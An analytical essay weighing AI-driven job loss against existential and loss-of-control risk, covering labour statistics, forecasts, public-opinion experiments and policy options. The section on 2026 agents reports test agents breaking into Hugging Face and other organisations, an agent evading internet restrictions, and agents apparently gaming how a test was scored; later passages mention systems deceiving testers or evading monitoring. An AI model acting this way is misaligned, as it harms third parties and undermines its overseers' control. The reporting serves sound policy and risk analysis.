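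Automated research would not by itself create a danger of extinction. A misaligned system that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would cripple itself by killing them, so a system that planned ahead would have reason to wait until robots could do that work. On this reasoning, people could lose control of AI well before machines can do all human work, but go extinct only after machines can do nearly all of it. A reckless system might not wait, and neither would a terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen.

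The order also depends on the route to catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace human labor fully or almost fully, so mass job loss would come first. Karnofsky's reversal of that order applies to a sudden takeover by a system that never needed to compete for jobs.

### Slow adoption and the length of the gap

Employment may well fall years before any loss of control over AI. An employer only needs software that does one job acceptably, and has an immediate reason to buy it. Loss of control requires systems that can plan over long periods and evade the people monitoring them. The International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities.

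Slow adoption weakens this case. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, working with the consulting firm Accenture, estimated that AI could automate or assist with 41% of work tasks today. But he told the Harvard Gazette that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, which he blames on poor data and untrained staff. He expects adoption to rise as cheaper, more specialised agents arrive. In September 2023, when the Census Bureau first asked, 3.7% of US firms reported using AI, according to Employ America, a policy research group. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The 2023 and 2026 figures aren't strictly comparable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, but most firms still don't use AI by this measure.

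AI developers, by contrast, can use their own systems as soon as the systems work. A capability might therefore speed up AI research years before it changes employment at an insurance company.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, is an early attempt to model how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to automate all of them. In his model, automation attracts investment in computing power and speeds up AI research, which lets AI automate further tasks sooner. He gave roughly even odds that the transition would take less than three years, and about an 80% chance that it would take less than ten.

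Davidson measured what AI could do, but jobs depend on what firms do with it. Suppose AI takes three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, and firms take five years to adopt each new capability. The job losses from the first 20% would then arrive two years after AI could do all cognitive work. Firms would probably adopt faster by then, but on these assumptions unemployment figures would give no useful warning.

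A newer model, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), does include jobs. The paper was written for the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. The paper presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

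*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Axios, 2026) reports that in the modest scenario, firms use AI for 4% of tasks by 2030, the economy is 1.6% larger than it would otherwise have been, and unemployment barely moves. In the substantial scenario, they use it for 12% of tasks, mostly to replace workers. Only the extreme scenario produces mass unemployment, which reaches 11.9% by 2030, with annual growth of 15.4%. Anthropic says that recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself, would probably drive this scenario. This fits Karnofsky's argument well. Judging by this model, if unemployment reaches double figures this decade, it will do so alongside automated AI research rather than years ahead of it.

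The model can't be used to determine which would come first, because it covers unemployment but not existential danger. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic's interactive version leaves out "possible catastrophic risks", government responses and financial crises. It also leaves out the fall in spending when workers lose their incomes, which could make unemployment worse than the scenarios show.

### The labour market in 2026

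The most detailed evidence on displacement comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from the US payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work AI could do. The study found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed occupations.

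Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

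Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had been diverging before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Employment of young workers fell about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference halved to 9 points when the economists adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. AI may still be the reason for the difference, since it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The firms in the sample are also larger than average.

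Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same damage in another source, the monthly government survey that produces the US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, and compared June to August 2026 with the previous four summers, because graduates' unemployment always peaks then. The graduates' unemployment rate in summer 2026 was 7.3%, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), within the earlier summers' range of 6.3% (2022) to 7.8% (2024). It hadn't risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but it still showed no increase over time.

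The two studies can both be right. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and goes into hotel management is missing from the payroll figures for exposed jobs, but she isn't unemployed. The government survey also includes few people from such a narrow group, so it could miss a modest effect. The economist David Deming offers a rival explanation in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). He says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence for a link with remote work. They warn that 2026 may be the first year in which enough firms used AI to show its effects on graduates, and that later classes could fare worse.

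National unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), but this makes the job market look healthier than it is. The number of people in work fell by about 120,000, and unemployment dropped because people left the labour force. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. Had it stayed at 62.5% with no more people in work, unemployment would have been about 5.1%. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes the smaller labour force to retirements and the Trump administration's immigration crackdown, and reports that building data centres for AI has added construction and manufacturing jobs.

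Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment looks poor so far, though it hasn't failed. He made it in May 2025, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), and allowed one to five years, so the window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. In November 2026, six months into that window, the unemployment rate was lower than a year before. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why* (2026) traces how Amodei's position has moved. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that people whose jobs were 90% automated would do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and in June he said that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

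Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the three scenarios, wrote in July that AI had not had a significant effect on the US labour market. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, than among other workers. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. But Lichtenberg adds that McCrory allows one exception, AI that automates innovation, which is essentially Karnofsky's PASTA.

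### AI research and runaway agents in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

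These are the developers' own measures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Writing 80% of the code is also much less than doing 80% of the research, because somebody must still decide what to try and judge whether the results mean anything. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

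Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is far steeper than any change in the employment figures. The gap among young workers took a year to widen from 15% to 19%.

AI agents also acted outside their authorised limits several times in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, even though the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI suspended much of its work with its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access.

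None of this was loss of control, since the companies stopped the systems and published accounts of what happened. METR thought the agents in the July case were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, which is closer to the boat that circled for points than to a bid for power. But OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. These incidents happened with US unemployment just above 4%, so trouble of this kind came before any wave of unemployment.

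### Forecasts of arrival

Forecasts of the two risks overlap. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Both dates fall inside the window for Amodei's unemployment forecast. OpenAI, Clark and Amodei are all in the business of selling AI, and they may be overestimating how fast it will improve. If so, the forecast dates for both risks would slip, probably together.

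Outside forecasters expect general AI later. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in late 2032. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The Institute's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI like that could replace most office workers and most AI researchers, so the forecast gives the same date for the economic and existential dangers and doesn't show which would follow sooner.

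### What would settle the order

Listing job loss as a near-term risk and extinction as a later one is right for partial displacement, which seems to have reached some young workers already. It doesn't fit full substitution, which needs capable robots as well as capable software and could easily come after AI that automates research. Mass unemployment through rapid partial displacement could come before or after such AI, depending mostly on how fast firms adopt AI. A more accurate list would have separate entries for partial displacement, mass unemployment and full substitution, and would date loss of control separately from extinction.

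Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities improve and spread through the economy, although his team warns that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. The observations below would help show whether mass unemployment or existential danger would come first.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Experienced workers in exposed occupations lose jobs in large numbers while AI research still needs human direction | Mass unemployment first |
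| Displaced workers stay unemployed for years although employers have many vacancies | Mass unemployment first, without AI that can do nearly everything |
| Cheap robots take over care, building and repair work before AI can run research projects | Full substitution before dangerous AI |
| AI completes months-long research projects that independent scientists accept, while unemployment stays near 4% | Dangerous AI first |
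| Agents evade monitoring for long periods, or keep working after their developers try to stop them | Loss of control first |

Governments already publish most of the figures they need for the first two rows. In November 2026, 28% of unemployed Americans had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, and a sustained rise in that share while firms were still hiring would be a warning. The evidence on AI research and agents comes largely from AI companies, which employ so few people that they could automate all of their research without visibly affecting national unemployment.

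## Does concern about one draw attention from the other?

Nobody knows whether mass unemployment or existential danger would come first, so people who fear one have a reason to want less talk about the other. Critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract the public and governments from harms AI already causes. Some people who fear extinction complain that long lists of everyday harms draw attention away from it, and both complaints assume that attention is limited.

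### The two complaints

In 2016 Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that misplaced fears about AI could misdirect resources. The complaint became much more common in spring 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause and a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. The statement, signed by company heads and leading researchers, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That June a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

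Sætra and Danaher collect other reactions to the Center's statement. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the statement regulatory interference and suggested that its real aim was to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. The linguist Emily Bender accused those warning about extinction of "ridiculous distraction tactics" and said they were not natural allies of people working on present harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru linked concern about extinction to an ideology grounded in eugenics.

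If money and attention grew enough to cover both subjects, Riedl's objection would no longer hold, but Bryson's would, because she objects to what she thinks the signatories wanted from governments. Serazio (2026) makes a commercial version of the charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that extinction warnings advertise how powerful the technology is.

Most of these critics were thinking more of bias, privacy and misinformation than of jobs. But some writers put jobs first. A 2023 article in The Conversation opened its list of "more tangible" risks with job loss and treated extinction as a longer-term matter.

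People who fear extinction complain about distraction less often. Tegmark did in 2024, when he said broad safety agendas were diverting governments. Häggström expected the two camps to accuse each other equally, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias and misinformation. AI safety researchers, who mostly study existential risk, rarely objected to ethicists' work, but they did object to being told to stop their own. Häggström sympathizes with AI safety, so he may judge its side more charitably. But Geoffrey Hinton fits his description. Hinton called replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and said in the same sentence that people need to confront bias and discrimination urgently.

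### What would count as distraction

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment in AI. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the faster development then made people worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, it would not necessarily have reduced attention to present harms. The paper gives more weight to the worry that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves. But it adds that recent company communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage a brand.

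Häggström explains why the effect could go either way. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 20 on extinction and 80 on other dangers. If extinction coverage rises to 50 articles and the total stays at 100, coverage of other dangers falls to 50. If the argument about extinction makes editors more interested in AI and the total rises to 150, coverage of other dangers rises to 100. Other dangers get more coverage if total coverage grows by more than extinction coverage does, and whether that happens is an empirical question.

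### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples by gender and ideology.

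Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, another's described its immediate harms, and the third's described its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ between groups.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 participants separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3, they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the extinction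 headlines changed the ratings. A dash means the article gives no estimate.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–10 scale) | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1–10 scale) | – | – | +0.14 |
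| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines did nothing, so the article adjusts for the number of tests. The only three figures in the table that remain significant after this adjustment are all increases, of 0.28 and 0.25 for existential risks and 0.18 for immediate risks.

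The only result that supports the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). It did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of one drawn at random from each category. The p-value in Study 3 implies that its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. "No consistent evidence of distraction" would describe the findings better than the article's title.

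An earlier experiment suggests the same. Häggström reports that Friedrich (2023) found greater support for tackling AI ethics problems among people who had first read about AI safety concerns.

However, participants can rate every risk highly, while a minister who spends the morning on extinction can't also spend it on job loss. Reading five headlines is also a small exposure compared with years of news coverage. The article estimates the effect on concern about immediate risks as a group, not job loss alone, and it doesn't cover whether reading about immediate harms lowers concern about extinction, which Tegmark's complaint would predict.

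### What polls and message tests measure

Participants in all of Hoes and Gilardi's groups rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones but about equal in impact. Since extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation, this suggests that such ratings are a poor measure of how bad people think an outcome would be.

Polls have similar problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, draw on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. The Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Across these countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues also write that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60% in various polls, including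 the Foundation's. But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the Foundation as the source for a fall in that concern from 67% to 36% in two years. The questions may have been worded differently, but until someone reconciles the figures, neither is a safe basis for claims about a trend.

Wording matters in polls about jobs too. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. "Permanently" suggests something worse than partial displacement, but "too many people" falls short of full substitution, so respondents may have had either partial displacement or full substitution in mind.

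Other researchers have tested which messages make people want to act. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest on average and existential risk lowest, although existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

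The paper suggests three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, which somewhat supports the third reason, since people can picture a bomb or an epidemic more easily than a takeover by machines.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a different test in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and extinction 14.

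| Source | What it measured | Job loss | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rated likelihood | Among the immediate risks, which scored higher | Scored lower |
| Seismic Foundation survey | Share of people concerned | 57% | About 60% or 36%, depending on who cites it |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Most and least compelling message | Highest of six themes | Lowest of six themes |
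| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act after reading | 58 out of 100 | 14 out of 100 |

Extinction did badly in both message tests, but the results for jobs differed. One reason may be that the American test had no environmental message. A theme's rank depends on the other themes tested, and one must come last even if every message is persuasive. People can also worry about a problem without acting on it. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

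These rankings don't show that one concern displaces another, because nobody had to give up one concern to hold the other. They also don't show which risk is greater. A person could rank job loss first because she thinks it is more likely, can imagine it, or believes a petition might help.

The rankings may also be out of date. Axios wrote in September 2026 that public anger about AI had until then centred on tangible harms such as lost jobs, deepfakes and higher power bills. Then the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. By then the companies had also disclosed that their agents had broken out of their limits, which gave the public a real event to picture.

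### Money, research and government time

Concern about one kind of AI risk could crowd out another within institutions even if public opinion never shifted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

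The best evidence on resources is a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which Häggström summarises. Grunewald tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after extinction warnings surged that spring, and found a substantial net increase over the rest of the year. But ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything about AI at the time, so the data can't show whether ethics would have gained even more without the extinction debate.

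Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, estimate that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding, and describe a small movement divided between people working on immediate harms and people working on extinction. Competition for this money can be fierce, and a foundation that moves its grants from one cause to the other will hurt the groups that lose them. But giving these initiatives another 0.1% of AI funding would at least double the amount available to the two causes together.

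Government time is scarcer than money because ministers' hours are fixed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a finding by the UK House of Lords that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, including cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation.

Two changes to official documents do look like crowding out. The 2026 International AI Safety Report no longer covers bias, and the EU's code of practice dropped discrimination during drafting but kept loss of control. Crawford thought people were being distracted from discrimination by algorithms, although other laws and reports still cover it. Neither document dropped job loss, since the safety report still covers it and the code never specified it.

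This competition probably affects job loss less than it affects bias. Labour ministries, statistical offices and unions already deal with employment, and their budgets don't depend on whether an AI summit discusses extinction. Campaigners for workers compete mostly with companies when they lobby. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts more than 530 ministerial-level meetings between the UK government and the AI industry or its allies, who outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. By comparison, campaigners against extinction are likely to take little time from campaigners for workers.

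### Assessing a risk and arguing about it

Sætra and Danaher think the two camps partly talk past each other because one is assessing risks and the other is judging the politics of discussing them. Assessing a risk means estimating how likely and how harmful an outcome is. Judging the politics means looking at who gains when people discuss the risk, and which futures the discussion makes seem normal or inevitable. Someone could accept that AI might cause extinction and still object to a public statement about it, if they thought companies would use the statement to escape regulation.

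The assessment draws on corporate risk management for more than the matrix of likelihood and impact. A chemical company may face spills next month and a long-term threat to its whole business, and a competent board prepares for both. The board should match its effort to the size of each risk and make sure its responses to different risks fit together. It can tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else, or end the activity that causes it. A government that took this approach might decide to tolerate the risk of extinction for now, but it would have to say so and defend the choice.

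Proportionality is less helpful when people disagree about the size of the risk, as these camps do. A ministry can't divide its staff in proportion to two risks if half its advisers put the chance of extinction at 10% and the other half put it close to zero. Sætra and Danaher also doubt that critics such as Bender and Gebru would agree to fill in a risk matrix with people whose motives they distrust. They mention a more modest option, a truce in which the camps campaign together on a few shared aims, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

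Häggström treats the size of the risk as the central disagreement. Meredith Whittaker, another critic in AI ethics, has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "ghost story". He concedes that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if she is wrong, trying to silence the discussion is a serious mistake. On this view, critics who complain about distraction still need to argue about whether the danger is real, which Häggström says ethicists rarely do. That is fair to critics who object only to the subject, but less fair to Riedl, who could think the danger is real but small and still want most of the money spent elsewhere.

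Häggström wants the two camps to unite against a third, the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will slow AI down. There is some basis for this. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), the investor Marc Andreessen argued in a single 2023 essay that fears of mass unemployment and existential risk were both overblown.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, offers a technical reason for the alliance. Companies don't know how to control their AI systems, so neither people who want less racist AI nor people who fear being killed by it can get what they want. This reasoning applies to bias, which is partly a failure of control, but not to job loss, which better control could hasten. An alliance that included unions would need a different shared grievance, and campaigners in 2026 have been looking for one.

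### Whether campaigners should lead with jobs or extinction

In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that rich people in San Francisco talking about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues symptoms of one disease, unaccountable investors and executives trying to concentrate power. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, says extinction is his main concern but campaigners have to "take side roads" to reach the subject.

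Turnout seems to support the message tests. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, with about 300 people. Around the same time, over 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project ended. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* treats this as a real-life repeat of the tests' finding. But signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a march, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

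The post also offers a precedent for starting with a narrow issue. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful material Instagram had shown her, and Parliament eventually passed an Online Safety Act that went far beyond the original complaint. But the Act still concerned online platforms. Moving from layoffs to superintelligence would be a bigger step, and people who joined to save their jobs might not take it.

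Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that they would. He fears that a popular movement will become an "omnicause" that takes up everybody's grievances and drops extinction from the laws it wins. He also thinks that AI safety's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could waste both. One reader of Transformer objected that unemployment is a problem of governance, not safety. McCoy answers Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever turns up organised will decide what the law contains.

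There is also a case for talking about extinction directly. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most ordinary people and policymakers haven't heard of extinction risk, while most AI policy organisations act as if the problem were persuading them. Alfour devised the plan that the campaign group ControlAI uses to approach lawmakers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* favours talking to the general public about everyday harms, but it credits ControlAI's three-person team with persuading more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

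*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives Alfour some support. It surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. But the respondents had chosen to attend, and 93% already thought the risk should be a global priority. They also heard an hour or two of argument, much more than a petition or an advertisement can provide. Direct warnings may therefore suit lawmakers and willing audiences, while jobs and other everyday harms may suit people who would never come to such an event.

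Some campaigns combine the two. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August that recorded participants' reactions to messages on AI risk. One sequence of messages worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems, including jobs and harm to children, then covered OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how much each part contributed.

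Ekō's petition page *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) uses the word "replace" to cover both risks. It can refer to a nurse losing her job to software or to human extinction, and the page says that AI should not "wipe us out". This makes a good slogan, but people who want the risks kept apart object to this kind of blurring. Using one word for both also ties the warning about extinction to a forecast about jobs, and if the forecast fails, some people may dismiss both.

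Andrew Ng, a long-standing critic of fears about superintelligence, objects to the message testing itself. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects them, while he distrusts organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. His objection is fair against a campaign that would stop talking about jobs as soon as another message tested better. It applies less to Sherman, who openly says that his main concern is extinction. But a displaced worker who joined Sherman's campaign could still reasonably ask what it would do for her.

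## Do the two risks call for the same policies?

A campaign uniting displaced workers and people who fear extinction would still have to ask legislators for specific laws. Most proposed measures address one risk and barely affect the other, and a few reduce one while slightly worsening the other. Slowing AI development is the strongest candidate for helping with both.

### Measures that protect incomes

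Retraining teaches displaced workers a trade that still pays. It can help if AI replaces only some kinds of work and someone can guess which trades will last, but not if AI replaces all work. Retraining can also speed up displacement. Joseph Fuller blamed untrained staff for many failed AI projects, so teaching office workers to use AI may help their employer manage with fewer of them.

Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who takes a lower-paid job. If a translator who earned $60,000 finds work at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays her $10,000 a year for a limited period. This gives her a reason to take the job instead of waiting for a better one, which shortens her time out of work. Wage insurance would not help her under full substitution, because there would be no other job for her to take.

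Longer unemployment benefits give people more time to look for work. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden, described in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, would extend benefits from 26 weeks to 52 if unemployment reached 8.5%. That suits a deep slump, but it would do nothing now for the young people whom firms have stopped hiring, because unemployment is near 4% and people who have never held a job generally can't claim benefits.

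A basic income would still work if there were no jobs at all. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. That is hard to imagine now, but much easier in an economy where machines did nearly all the work and the government could tax their owners. A basic income would not make a misaligned system any safer. It would also leave people dependent on the state that paid them, as Kulveit and colleagues warned.

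Taxes on AI could pay for any of these policies. CBS News reports that Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would create a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI usage and a 50% tax on excess profits. A bill that Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August would tax tokens, the small chunks of text that AI systems process, at a rate that rises with unemployment. The money would go towards creating jobs.

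A tax on profits barely changes what an employer pays for AI, but a tax on tokens raises the price and could save some jobs. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and software that does the same work uses $4 of tokens an hour. A 50% token tax raises the software's cost to $6, so the employer would still replace the worker. The tax would save the job only if the software cost more than $20 an hour before the tax. A token tax therefore raises money but saves few jobs where AI is far cheaper than people.

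The effect of such a tax on existential risk depends on what it covers. A tax only on tokens that customers buy would miss the AI that developers run for their own research, the use that worries people like Karnofsky. A tax on the computing power used for training would slow frontier development directly.

Wide ownership of AI capital, for instance through a public fund that holds shares in AI companies, would pay people dividends whether or not they worked. A share is property and carries a vote, so it should be harder for a government to take away than a cash benefit. But a citizen who owns one three-hundred-millionth of a fund has very little say over what the companies do.

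### Measures that make AI systems safer

Safety tests look for dangerous abilities, and audits check whether a company ran the tests and acted on them. Their value depends on whether the tests can find the danger, which is doubtful if a system can deceive its testers. They don't directly affect employment, but a bank or hospital will buy a model more readily if outsiders have tested it, so good testing may speed up automation.

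Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, addresses extinction risk more directly than anything else on the list, but it has a stronger version of the same side effect.

Slowing frontier development gives safety researchers time to find faults and delays the machines needed to replace human labor entirely. It could also reduce unemployment from partial displacement, because unemployment depends partly on how fast workers lose their jobs.

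However, a pause in training new models would be slow to help workers, because it wouldn't stop firms from using the models already on sale, and most American firms have not adopted any. Partial displacement could therefore continue for years during a pause. A pause in one country might also just let developers in another take the lead.

| Measure | Partial displacement | Full substitution | Loss of control | Main limit |
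|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Helps if the new trade lasts | Little use | No effect | Nobody knows which trades will last |
| Wage insurance | Helps people back into work | Little use | No effect | Needs a job to top up |
| Basic income | Helps, at high cost | Prevents destitution | No effect | Leaves people dependent on the state |
| Taxes on AI usage or profits | Raise money, save few jobs | Raise money | Little effect unless they cover training | Only countries with AI companies or customers to tax can collect them |
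| Wide ownership of AI capital | Small dividends | Large dividends | No direct effect; may weaken support for a pause | Each owner has little influence |
| Safety tests and audits | May speed it up | May speed it up | Help if the tests detect the danger | A capable system might deceive its testers |
| Alignment research | May speed it up | May speed it up | Helps directly | Obedient machines still replace people |
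| Slower frontier development | Some help, with a delay | Postpones it | Buys time | Existing models stay in use; other countries may not slow down |

These ratings are judgements, and someone who expects gradual disempowerment rather than a sudden takeover would rate ownership higher and alignment lower.

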